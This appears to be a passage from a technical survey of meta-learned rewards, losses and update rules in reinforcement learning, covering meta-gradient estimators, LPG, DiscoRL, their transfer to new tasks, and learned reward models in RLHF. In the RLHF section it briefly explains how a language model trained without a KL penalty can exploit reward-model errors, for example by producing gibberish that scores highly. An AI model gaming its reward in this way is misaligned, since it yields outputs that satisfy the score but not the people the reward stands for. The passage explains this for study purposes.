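which is a shallow bowl covered in ripples, and larger values of $w$ make the ripples narrower. Take $w = 100$ and $x = 5$. The bowl's slope there is 0.1, but the ripples add a slope anywhere between −3.2 and +3.2, so the exact derivative at a nearby point says almost nothing about the bowl. Evolution strategies compare the loss at points scattered around $x$. The ripples change those values by at most 0.1, however steep they are. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the illustration, an estimate from one pair of points on opposite sides of $x$ has a typical error of about 0.2, compared with about 2.3 for one exact derivative.

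### Experience that the rule helped to gather

A meta-gradient that treats experience as fixed leaves out part of the effect of $\eta$. Suppose a higher learning rate makes an agent try a second slot machine early on, and the agent discovers that it pays more. The later policies are better because of what the earlier one tried. The gradient for the return of the policy after $k$ updates is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\Big(\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_k}\log p(\tau;\theta_k) + \sum_{j<k}\Big(\frac{d\theta_j}{d\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(D_j;\theta_j)\Big)R(\tau)\Big]$$

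where $\tau$ is an episode played with the policy after $k$ updates and $R(\tau)$ is its return. The sum, called the sampling correction, credits the earlier policies for the experience they collected. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, point out that LIRPG, LPG and the method of Xu and colleagues all omit it. Zheng and colleagues' later lifetime return gives similar credit across episodes.

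The correction has high variance because it contains the gradient of the log-probability of a whole batch of experience, which is a sum over all the episodes in the batch. An inner batch 100 times as large makes the random part of that sum about 10 times as large, whereas larger batches usually reduce noise.

Vuorio and colleagues tested the correction on simple agents that repeatedly chose between options with random payoffs. The outer loop started from nine different settings and tuned two learning rates, one for the early part of the lifetime and one for the late part. With the correction, it reached the same optimum as a reference method that changed each learning rate slightly and measured the result. Without the correction, it moved away from that optimum.

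They then measured bias and variance for windows of 1 to 79 updates, taking bias as the average distance from the true meta-gradient at 25 settings. Longer windows usually reduced the bias, though perhaps not at every length. The full window with the correction had no bias, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a one-update window without the correction. Part of that gap exists because the one-update gradient is about ten times too small. Evolution strategies had less variance than the unbiased gradient in this test. *One Step at a Time* (2021) reports the same trade-off for window length, using 2,048 meta-gradients for each estimate. It measures bias against a 40-update window, so it does not measure any bias in that window.

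The last test was a grid world where two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps. The outer loop tuned a small network that set how random the agent's policy was, based on its recent rewards. The window length largely determined which solution the outer loop reached. The sampling correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Evolution strategies found a good solution quickly, then lost it. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that every estimator had severe drawbacks, though they tested only a few simple problems with a limited search over settings.

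They also found that several earlier methods, such as DiCE, add bias to the meta-gradient. These methods replace its second derivative with an estimate of what it would be if the agent followed the average policy gradient. But the agent follows the gradient of the batch it actually collected, so ordinary differentiation of that update is already correct.

### Aiming at a later policy

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, took later updates into account without differentiating through them. The agent makes $K$ updates with the current rule and reaches $\theta_K$. The program then continues for another $L-1$ updates and adds one ordinary gradient step on the outer objective. The result is a target, $\tilde\theta$. The outer loop changes $\eta$ so that the first $K$ updates end closer to the target:

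$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, \mu\big(\tilde\theta,\, \theta_K(\eta)\big)$$

where $\mu$ measures distance, for example the KL divergence between the two policies. The program treats the target as a constant, so it differentiates through only $K$ updates however far away the target is. With squared distance, a target half a gradient step beyond $\theta_K$ gives exactly the ordinary meta-gradient.

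In the two-action example used for LIRPG, suppose the learned rewards already favour the good action by 0.125 and the agent starts at $\theta = 0$. One update moves $\theta$ to 0.031, and the ordinary meta-gradient for the good action's reward is 0.0625. Nine more updates and half a step on the outer return give a target of $\theta = 0.432$. The meta-gradient with this target is 0.20, about three times as large.

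The method can also amplify a mistake. Suppose the learned rewards favour the bad action by 0.125 instead. Nine more updates take the agent from −0.031 to −0.310, and the half step brings it back only to −0.188. The target is still on the wrong side of the agent, so the outer loop lowers the good action's reward by 0.08 times its step size, whereas the ordinary meta-gradient would raise it. Flennerhag and colleagues proved that some targets guarantee improvement when gradients are exact and steps are small, and noted that a target should align with the direction in which the objective improves. Only the final gradient step provides information about whether the rule is taking the agent somewhere good.

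"Bootstrapped Meta-Learning" reports the best result at the time on the Atari games for model-free agents, which do not use a model of the environment. It also tunes how often a Q-learning agent acts at random, without differentiating through the agent's updates.

Bootstrapping has also helped outside reinforcement learning. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) applies it to neural fields, networks that each store one signal, such as an image. It improved results and stabilised training even with $K$ held fixed, so the benefit there did not come only from a longer horizon. One worry was that the outer loop might reduce the distance to the target to zero by leading the learner to a point where further updates changed nothing. This did not happen in those experiments, because the target stayed ahead of the learner.

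### The same gradient with less memory

Another approach is to compute the truncated gradient using less memory. The agent's update contains a gradient, so the meta-gradient contains a gradient of a gradient. Programs normally compute both gradients by reverse-mode differentiation, which runs the calculation forwards, stores the intermediate results, and then works backwards. Forward-mode differentiation carries the derivative along during the forward run, so it does not have to store those results.

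Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, combined forward-mode and reverse-mode differentiation. The meta-gradient requires the product $v^\top H$, where $v$ is a vector and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's loss. The Hessian is symmetric, so $v^\top H = (Hv)^\top$. The program can therefore compute $Hv$ instead, by applying forward mode to the ordinary backward pass. This requires changing only a few lines of code.

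They tested this on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters, windows of two to eight updates, and three common outer-loop tasks, including tuning a separate learning rate for every parameter. In about 80% of configurations, the memory for intermediate results fell by roughly 75%. Each outer update took 12% less time in the median case and 25% less at best. For larger models of up to 16 billion parameters, this memory fell by a factor of about 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on TPUs.

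The savings apply to the memory that a program reuses from one inner update to the next. The program still stores the agent's parameters and optimiser state for each update in the window, so this storage grows in proportion to the window's length. The method mainly makes it possible to tune rules for larger networks, and it does not change the bias of a short window. Kemaev and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement learning agents.

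### Giving the rule a clock

A good learner should explore more when it has more time left, but LPG and LPO receive no information about how long training will last. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave both rules the fraction of the lifetime that had passed, $n/N$, and also gave LPG the logarithm of the total length $N$. They tuned both rules with evolution strategies, scoring each candidate by the agent's return at the end of its full lifetime.

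LPG trains on many tasks, and the scores of two candidates are hard to compare if one had an easier task. Jackson and colleagues therefore tested each pair of candidates, $\eta + \sigma\epsilon$ and $\eta - \sigma\epsilon$, on the same task. They counted only which did better, so tasks with large rewards had no more influence than others.

On grid worlds not used for tuning, the new version of LPG had a higher final return than the original at every lifetime length tested, averaged over five tuning runs and 128 test seeds. On one task with rare rewards, the new version reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps that the original needed. Agents with longer lifetimes kept their policies random for longer, so their returns were lower early in training and higher at the end. Adding a hand-made learning-rate schedule to the original LPG made no significant difference.

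Early in the agent's lifetime, the new LPO behaved much like the original, with rollback for actions that looked bad. By the end, it instead restrained increases in the probability of good actions and let the probability of bad ones fall freely. It also moved from encouraging random behaviour to discouraging it.

Jackson and colleagues then tuned the new LPG with truncated meta-gradients, and final returns were lower than with evolution strategies at every lifetime length. The size of the agent's updates changed during training in almost the same way whether the lifetime was short or long. This makes sense, because the return at the end of a short window depends little on how much training will follow. Since evolution strategies scored whole lifetimes and meta-gradients scored short windows, the whole difference may come from the window rather than from how the gradient was estimated.

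Evolution strategies should also become less efficient as $\eta$ gains parameters, because the number of samples they need grows in proportion. They still worked here with LPG's network, which has roughly 200,000 parameters and is large for a learned rule.

### Which search method suits which rule

Rules can also be found by methods other than gradients and evolution strategies. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie and colleagues compared several approaches. They tuned neural networks with evolution strategies, or with meta-gradients for LPG. They also trained new networks, of the same size or half as wide, to copy the tuned networks' outputs, and searched for formulas that did the same. Finally, they asked a language model, o3-mini, to propose improvements to a hand-made algorithm, given the scores of its earlier proposals.

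These methods have been applied to LPO's drift function, LPG and several learned optimisers. One of these optimisers, OPEN, has inputs that measure common difficulties in reinforcement learning, such as inactive neurons.

| Learned part | Inputs | On the tuning tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO's drift function | 7 | Language model worst | Language model best |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | Language model best | Language model best |
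| OPEN without memory | 20 | Language model and formulas failed | Language model and formulas failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Evolved network did well | Language model beat the evolved network |
| LPG | 19 | Not compared | Copied networks had higher average scores than the original |

The language model was a good choice when the rule had few inputs with clear meanings and there was a good algorithm to start from. It needed to test only tens of candidates, whereas an earlier evolutionary search for an optimiser formula tested 30,000. LPG's prediction has no assigned meaning, so there was no suitable starting algorithm, and Goldie and colleagues did not try the language model there. When a rule had many inputs, tuning a network was practically the only way to use them all. Copying a tuned network into another of the same size sometimes improved results on new tasks and needed no further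 experience from the environments, so they recommend trying it, except for rules whose memory runs over a very long period. Copies for OPEN with memory did badly.

The language model's results on new tasks partly reflect extra tuning, because its optimisers used a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had tuned for the starting algorithm in each environment, including the new ones. For OPEN with memory, the model's best proposal was very similar to Adam, the standard optimiser it started from. That result is at least as much evidence for using a well-tuned standard optimiser as for discovery by language model. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and newer models may handle more inputs.

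Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the computation required, so luck could change the ranking in any row. They also did not compare evolution strategies with meta-gradients on the same rule, and instead cite Jackson and colleagues' LPG experiment for the claim that evolution often finds better rules.

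## Do learned rewards and rules work outside their training tasks?

The outer loop tunes a reward, loss or rule on particular tasks, using agents with particular actions, networks and training lengths. Anyone who reuses the result will probably change at least one of these. Hand-designed algorithms set a high standard for reuse, since the same PPO loss can train agents to play Atari games or control robots.

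### When nothing changes

Instead of a learned reward or loss, methods such as MAML and RL² carry over the policy itself. Zheng and colleagues compared both with their learned reward in their grid worlds, and RL² did best when nothing changed between tuning and testing. Agents using MAML or RL² did well from the start because they already knew how to get around the grid. An agent trained on the learned reward starts with a random policy and has to learn even how to walk to an object, but it still overtook MAML and ended at about the same level as RL².

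*Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG) reports a similar result for a learned loss on GoalAnt, when the targets came from the same distribution as in tuning. RL² solved the task extremely fast. EPG's agents matched RL²'s final performance, but needed 8,192 steps to do so from random weights. MAML reached about the same level with one gradient step, computed from 8,192 steps of experience.

Zheng and colleagues point out that their method is a special case of RL², with the policy's parameters $\theta$ as the memory and a policy gradient step on the learned reward as the recurrent update. RL² can learn any update its network can express, so it has more freedom to specialise.

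In their account, a learned reward holds knowledge about *what* to do, such as finding out whether A or C is worth more, while a policy holds knowledge about *how* to do it, such as which output moves the agent left. Knowledge in the reward affects behaviour slowly, because it works only through learning, but it should still be useful to an agent with a different body or learning algorithm. They do not claim that rewards are a better place to store knowledge in general.

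### New actions

Zheng and colleagues tested this account in Random ABC. They reversed the controls of some new agents, so that left moved them right and up moved them down, and gave others four extra actions for moving diagonally. The reward still helped both groups. MAML and RL² did poorly with reversed controls because the policies they carried over were strongly biased towards the old controls. Those policies could not run with the extra actions without changes, because they had outputs for only four moves.

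Reversing the controls is an easy test for the learned reward. A new policy starts with random weights, so it has not yet learned which output moves the agent left or right. As long as the reward depends only on where the agent goes, learning will proceed the same way on average. The result does confirm that the reward did not depend much on the actions themselves, which was not obvious in advance because Zheng and colleagues define the reward network's input history to include past actions.

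Diagonal moves are a more informative test because they let an agent reach objects along paths that no agent took during tuning. The reward network therefore had to produce sensible rewards for new sequences of states.

The comparison also puts RL² at a disadvantage. Its tuning used the same controls in every lifetime, so learning to check them would not have helped. If the controls had varied, RL² might have learned to try each move first and then adapt, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

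EPG's loss would have trouble with a new set of actions, because its inputs include the action and the policy's output, and the meaning of both would change. LPG avoids this problem because its rule receives only the probability of the chosen action. Oh and colleagues tuned it on environments with 2, 9 or 18 actions.

### A new learning algorithm

Zheng and colleagues tuned the reward through the updates of actor-critic agents, which use a policy gradient and a learned value estimate. They then trained new Q-learning agents on this reward in Random ABC and compared them with Q-learning agents trained on the outer reward. The learned reward helped the Q-learning agents too. This is their best evidence for the what-and-how account, because the meta-gradient could have produced a reward that suited only the agents it was tuned on. The comparison could not include MAML or RL² because they transfer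 a policy, which does not provide Q-values.

Random ABC is a favourable case, though, because any learner can use the fact that B is never worth visiting and either A or C may be best. The penalty shortly before a swap in Non-stationary ABC instead reflects how a policy gradient agent learns. It is unclear whether the same penalty would help Q-learning agents, which often explore by acting at random a fixed fraction of the time. Sorg's fishing example is more extreme, since the best reward there reversed the designer's ranking of fish and worms to suit the agent's short lifetime.

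A learned reward can contain information about the task, the learner or both, but only the information about the task should transfer to a different learner. Zheng and colleagues tested this transfer in an environment where information about the learner probably mattered little.

### New networks

A learned loss or rule acts on the outputs of the agent's network, so the agent can in principle use any network that produces the same outputs. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft and colleagues tuned EPG's loss on RandomWalker with policies that had two layers of 64 units, then used it to train policies with different numbers of layers, numbers of units and activation functions. The new policies learned to walk, but not as well as policies with the original design.

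One likely reason is that the outer loop fitted the loss to one network and a fixed step size of 0.001, and a step of that size can change another network's behaviour by a larger or smaller amount.

LPG was tuned on more varied agents, some of them tables with a separate entry for each state and others small neural networks. On Atari, Oh and colleagues used it to train a network with three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units. They chose a new learning rate for that network because the automatic choice of rates works only during tuning, when there are many lifetimes to compare. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report that DiscoRL's rule also works for agents with many more parameters than those used to discover it.

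### Longer training

EPG broke down when agents trained for longer than in tuning. Houthooft and colleagues tuned a loss on RandomHopper with lifetimes of 128 updates, then used it to train new agents for 1,536. Returns declined after update 128 and eventually crashed. The outer loop had scored each loss by the return after the last of the 128 updates, so any later damage to the policy did not affect the score.

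Changing how lifetimes began allowed new agents to keep learning past the old horizon, in a test that ran to 12 times the original length. Instead of always starting with random weights, each agent started from a policy sampled from those that earlier lifetimes had produced, so the loss was also tuned to work for partly trained agents. This made the loss useful for longer training, but no better at handling situations it was never tuned for.

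The remedy for LPG was the clock described in the previous section. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues say that DiscoRL's rule kept working when agents trained on much more data than in the discovery runs. Zheng and colleagues did not test their reward over longer lifetimes. In Random ABC, a reward that favours the better object once the agent has tried both should work for any length. In Non-stationary ABC, the reward network may have learned to count episodes, in which case its tuning would not have prepared it for lifetimes longer than 1,000 episodes.

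### Targets on the other side

The GoalAnt experiment changed the task itself, with targets always on the ant's right during tuning and on its left during testing. Agents trained with EPG's loss quickly learned to reach the new targets. RL²'s ant still walked right, but more slowly, so the unusually low reward had affected its memory without leading to a better response. MAML's ant at first walked right at its usual speed. After ten gradient updates, each based on 8,192 steps, MAML did better than RL² but still learned far more slowly than EPG. It could recover because its updates are ordinary policy gradient steps, which work whichever side the targets are on.

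The comparison is fair in that all three methods were tuned on only one side, the same for each. But the test on the other side may not have differed much from tuning. According to the appendix, GoalAnt also varies the ant's starting rotation. If it did so here, some ants in tuning already had to walk to their own left. The appendix also says that the loss received the reward, which was the ant's speed towards the target. A loss that reinforced whatever actions raised that speed would work equally well on both sides.

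Houthooft and colleagues call this generalisation rudimentary. They expect a loss tuned on the ant to be useless for something like Space Invaders, whereas a standard loss can train agents for either. They write that "EPG gains on performance by losing on generality". MetaGenRL's loss transferred somewhat further, to Hopper but not to LunarLander.

Learned rewards have the same difficulty with new kinds of task, as Pappalardo and colleagues found with the robot arm.

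### From toy worlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues tested LPG on tasks much further from its training tasks. They took the rule they had tuned on 15 small environments and used it to train agents on 57 Atari games from screen images. The agents outperformed humans on 14 games. LPG was behind A2C overall but beat it on a few games, such as Tutankham. On Yars' Revenge, its agent settled early on a poor policy.

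Oh and colleagues chose the best version of the rule, its learning rate and the strength of the prediction update based on results on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, then used the same choices on all 57 games. Two of the 57 were therefore not strictly unseen. Each agent also learned an estimate of $\hat\pi$ for every state and subtracted it from the actual $\hat\pi$, a hand-designed addition that slightly improved the Atari scores. Neither the selection nor the added term is likely to explain the result. LPG learned slowly on Breakout even though it was one of the games used for selection.

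The count of 14 does not measure how far above or below human performance each agent was. Oh and colleagues also plotted LPG alongside well-known algorithms from different years, but warned that the comparison is only approximate because the algorithms used different networks and prepared the images differently.

The number of games on which LPG beat humans rose quickly as Oh and colleagues added training environments. The chains with delayed rewards helped especially. But they compared only three sets of environments, and the larger sets also contained new kinds of environment, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of more environments from that of more useful ones.

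### Choosing the training environments

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, found that both the number and the kind of tuning environments affect how well LPG works on new tasks. They tuned LPG on randomly generated grid worlds, called levels, which varied in size, walls, objects and episode length. They then used the resulting rules to train new agents on MinAtar, a simplified set of Atari games. Rules tuned on more random levels did better, but a rule tuned on five levels that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand beat one tuned on 64 random levels.

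Their method, GROOVE (General RL Optimizers Obtained Via Environment Design), finds useful levels automatically. For each level $M$, it trains one agent with the current rule $\eta$ and another with A2C, and compares their final returns:

$$\text{regret}(\eta, M) = V_M(\text{A2C}) - V_M(\eta)$$

A large regret means the level is learnable but the current rule is bad at it. GROOVE stores 4,000 high-regret levels and draws from them half of the time, and otherwise it tries new random levels.

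Measuring the learned rule's regret against A2C works better than measuring it against the best possible policy. Suppose that on a very hard maze the learned rule scores 0, A2C scores 0.05 and a perfect policy would score 1. Regret against the perfect policy is 1, so the outer loop would keep training on a level where the rule has little chance of improving. Regret against A2C is only 0.05. In the MinAtar tests, rules tuned with the A2C comparison did significantly better on all four games.

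PPO was a worse comparison agent than A2C, even though it is usually stronger. Jackson and colleagues found that PPO did worse than A2C on these grid worlds. They also note that LPG's form can represent A2C but not PPO, so LPG may be unable to solve some levels that PPO can. GROOVE's choice of levels therefore depends on a hand-designed algorithm that resembles the rule GROOVE is tuning.

On new random grid worlds, plain LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE. The two were about equal on the half of the levels where they scored highest. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, and they tied on Montezuma's Revenge. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 200 tries. However, the games are not independent, because each method used the same five tuned rules on all of them.

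This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the literature because both methods used the same form of rule and the same shared settings, which Jackson and colleagues had tuned for LPG, and they repeated the whole tuning process five times. However, GROOVE used more experience, since it also had to train the A2C agents. Both methods also tuned their rules only on grid worlds, without the delayed chains that had helped Oh and colleagues, so the 39 wins are against a version of LPG that may be weaker than the original.

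GROOVE did worse on Atari than the best hand-designed algorithms. Jackson and colleagues also tried Procgen, a suite of games whose levels are generated by a program. A2C fails to learn most of these games, so they chose four that it could. GROOVE did better on two, LPG on one, and there was no difference on the fourth. To save computation, they used only simple training environments, and they caution that their conclusions might not hold for more complex ones. Their version of LPG takes three hours to tune on a single GPU, which makes it practical for others to check.

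### Discovering a rule on richer environments

DiscoRL trained its rules in complex environments instead. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues tested Disco57 on two suites it had not seen, ProcGen and DMLab-30 (a set of tasks in 3D worlds). Disco103 was trained on both suites, so they test transfer only for Disco57. They also tested both rules on Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which neither rule had seen.

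*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 transferred to ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, and that Disco103 was stronger. The project page describes the results across benchmarks as better than or competitive with the state of the art, but doesn't give scores for each suite. The observations and actions in these environments are very different from Atari's, so this is wider transfer than any earlier learned rule had shown.

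Oh, Kemaev and colleagues attribute the improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 to more numerous, varied and complex environments and to more experience, but these all changed together, along with the number of agents. GROOVE's experiments suggest that the choice of environments matters in itself, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment at DiscoRL's scale. Only Disco103's weights are public, so other researchers would also have to repeat the discovery run to check how well Disco57 transfers.

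Luo tested how much Disco103's performance depends on the auxiliary loss, which trains predictions toward human-designed targets. In Catch, removing this loss made almost no difference on an 8 × 8 grid. On a 16 × 16 grid, removing it lowered the final score by 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.95), where 1 is perfect play. When Luo moved the reward partway through training, agents without the auxiliary loss adapted slightly faster on the small grid, but on the large grid their final score was 0.43 lower than that of agents with it.

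So the learned targets were enough for the easy version of a new game, but not for the harder one. A test on one small game can therefore give the wrong idea of which parts of a rule transfer. The learned targets may still contribute more than this result suggests, because the outer loop always tuned them together with the auxiliary loss.

### Comparisons that are still missing

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* reports a "severe lack of comparison" between methods, and its own experiments compare ways of tuning a rule. No study described here has tested a learned reward, a learned loss and a learned update rule under the same change on the same tasks. The tests also tend to change several things at once. When LPG went from toy worlds to Atari, the tasks, the observations and the agent's network all changed, so it is unclear which of these changes made it perform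 worse than A2C.

The learned rule and the hand-designed baseline also get different amounts of computation to prepare for the new tasks, and a fairer test would give them the same amount.

| | New task | New actions | New learning algorithm | New network | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward (Zheng and colleagues) | New object values within the same family only | Works with reversed and added moves | Works for Q-learning in one small world | Not tested | Not tested |
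| Learned loss (EPG) | Works for targets on the other side; probably fails on unrelated tasks | Not tested | Not tested | Learns to walk, but less well | Collapses unless tuning starts from partly trained policies |
| LPG and GROOVE | LPG above human level on 14 of 57 Atari games; GROOVE beats LPG on 39 | Works | Does not apply, since the rule is the algorithm | Works with new learning rates | Works better with a clock |
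| DiscoRL | Works on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban; Disco57 also on ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Works | Does not apply, since the rule is the algorithm | Works for much larger agents | Works with much more data |
| MAML | Goes the wrong way, then recovers slowly | Poor with reversed moves; cannot use added ones | Cannot be used | Not tested | Not tested |
| RL² | Goes the wrong way | Poor with reversed moves; cannot use added ones | Cannot be used | Not tested | Not tested |

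## How are learned rewards used in training language models?

Developers can train a language model like any other reinforcement learning agent. The prompt $x$ and the text so far form the state, the next word or word fragment (a token) is the action, and a complete response $y$ is an episode. But the environment doesn't score responses, so developers have to build a way to score them. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example responses, then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and finally train the language model on the reward model's scores.

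The reward model gives each response a number $r(x,y;\eta)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, and training chooses $\eta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y;\eta) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The second term is a KL penalty for moving away from it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model trained without the penalty may exploit the reward model's errors, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions gibberish that scores highly.

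The best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer 1% of the time and a good one otherwise, and the reward model wrongly rates the bad answer 2 points higher. The best policy then gives the bad answer 7% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$.

These three stages have no outer loop, because none of them adjusts the reward according to what the trained model does. An outer loop would change $\eta$ based on how the trained model performs on a more trusted signal, such as new human judgements or tests that run a generated program.

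### Fitting the reward to the behaviour it causes

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, formulated human-feedback training as a bilevel problem. At the lower level, an agent maximises the learned reward and reaches the policy $\theta^*(\eta)$. At the upper level, people compare pairs of that policy's own trajectories, and $\eta$ should make their choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Earlier methods also collected comparisons on the current policy's behaviour, but treated them as fixed data when they updated the reward. If $U_\eta$ is the log-probability of the person's choice, the full gradient is

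$$\nabla_\eta G = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta U_\eta\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[U_\eta \sum_t \nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta^*(\eta)}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

with the sum running over both trajectories. The first term is the usual update of a reward model, and the second accounts for the effect of $\eta$ on which trajectories people see. To compute it, Chakraborty and colleagues need the derivative of $\theta^*$ with respect to $\eta$, and they use the formula that BARFI uses at the end of learning. They evaluate it after a limited number of policy gradient steps, because the agent has not fully converged.

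Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, not language models. Simulated teachers ranked the robots' behaviour by the true reward, with some mistakes and shortsightedness built in. Averaged over five seeds, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods and came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. When the researchers inspected behaviour on a door-opening task, their agent opened the door, while one trained with an earlier method, PEBBLE, got stuck.

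*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes the upper level of such methods as refining the reward model so that the resulting policy better matches human preferences. PARL's objective for human feedback differs slightly in that it measures how well the reward predicts people's choices between the policy's outputs, rather than how much people like those outputs.

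A small example shows the difference. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that with a KL penalty the lower level has the exact solution given above. The reward can then be read off the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that cancels, and the two levels collapse into one. Suppose there are two possible answers, everyone prefers the first, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. If the trained model gives the better answer with probability $p$, the implied reward also predicts people's choice between the two with probability $p$. Two sampled answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. When they are the same, the choice is a coin toss, so the average loss is

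$$2p(1-p)(-\ln p) + \big[1 - 2p(1-p)\big]\ln 2$$

The loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, falls to 0.54 at about $p = 0.77$, and climbs back to 0.69 as $p$ approaches 1. The model with the lowest loss gives the worse answer about 23% of the time, because a model that always gives the better one produces pairs of identical answers, which nobody can rank. The usual update treats the pairs as fixed, so it would keep pushing $p$ towards 1. Real models rarely give the same answer twice, but two equally good answers are just as hard to rank. PARL's general form avoids the problem if the designer can score the policy's behaviour directly.

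### A gradient from two policies

PARL's gradient, like BARFI's, requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares ten earlier methods, and PARL is the only one of them that needs second derivatives. Most of the others use a penalty, as Zeng and colleagues do.

Let $f$ be the outer loss and $J$ the agent's return under the learned reward. The method trains two policies. The first, $\pi$, maximises $J$, and the second, $\pi_w$, maximises $J - w f$ for a small $w$, so it leans slightly towards what the designer wants. The gradient of the outer loss is then approximately

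$$\nabla_\eta f + \frac{1}{w}\Big(\nabla_\eta J(\eta,\pi) - \nabla_\eta J(\eta,\pi_w)\Big)$$

Gradient descent on it raises the reward for whatever the second policy does more often than the first. In the two-action example used for LIRPG, with both learned rewards at 0 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the first policy takes the good action 50% of the time. With $w = 0.1$, the second takes it 52.498% of the time. The estimated slope for the good action's reward is $0.02498/0.1 = 0.2498$, and the exact value is 0.25. Dividing by 0.1 also makes any sampling error in the difference ten times as large.

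Zeng and colleagues update the reward and both policies together, instead of retraining the policies each time $\eta$ changes. They prove that this converges to a point where the outer gradient is zero, even as the entropy bonus shrinks to zero. The guaranteed rate is very slow, though. Halving the bound on the squared gradient takes about a thousand times as many steps, or eight times as many if the entropy bonus stays fixed.

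They also tested the method on small, four-layer language models, which learned to write cheerful tweets. It beat both standard RLHF and a version that alternated between updating the reward and the policy without the correction. A rule-based sentiment analyser replaced the human raters and also scored the final tweets. This is a fair test of whether the outer loop optimises its signal, but it does not show whether people would prefer the tweets.

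*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same penalty technique without learning a reward. Its upper level trains the model directly on preference pairs, and its lower level keeps the loss on example responses close to its minimum.

### Correcting the scores of unfinished programs

The outer signal is easier to trust when a computer can check the answer. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used unit tests, which run a finished program on prepared inputs, to correct the training data of a process reward model. Such a model scores partial solutions as well as finished ones. FunPRM prompts a language model to write eight programs for each problem, each as separate functions. The reward model scores each program after every function, and FunPRM picks the program with the highest average score.

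Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\eta$ for the corrections to its training data, because the inner learner is the reward model and no language model trains on this reward.

Unit tests cannot check a partial program, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model complete each one several times and scored it by the fraction of completions that were correct. These scores are noisy. If a partial program has an even chance of being completed correctly, a score based on four completions has a one-in-eight chance of being 0 or 1.

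The correction works as follows:

1. Each partial program $s_i$ has a noisy score $\hat r_i$ and an adjustable correction $\eta_i$. The corrected score is $\hat r_i + \eta_i$, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
2. The reward model $f_\theta$ takes one gradient step towards the corrected scores, which gives $\theta'$.
3. The updated model scores finished programs, and the outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ measures its error against the unit-test results.
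4. The outer loop changes every $\eta_i$ to reduce that error, and the process repeats.

With a squared-error loss, the chain rule through the single step gives, up to a constant from averaging,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial \eta_i} = 2\alpha\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_i) \cdot \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{out}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The correction for a partial program rises if teaching the reward model to score that program higher would also improve its predictions for finished programs. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues estimate the product by shifting $\theta$ slightly in both directions along $\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{out}}$ and comparing the results.

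This adds no new evidence about the partial program. A finished program contains its beginning, so the reward model may treat the two as similar. The correction could then lower the score of a sound beginning because the ending was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 601 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 800 problems from BigCodeBench, which are more practical. They tested it on later LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

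| Model writing the programs | Problems | One program | Best other way of choosing among eight | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O4-mini (High) | 131 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 454 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 454 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 454 | 18.0 | 19.4 | 21.4 |
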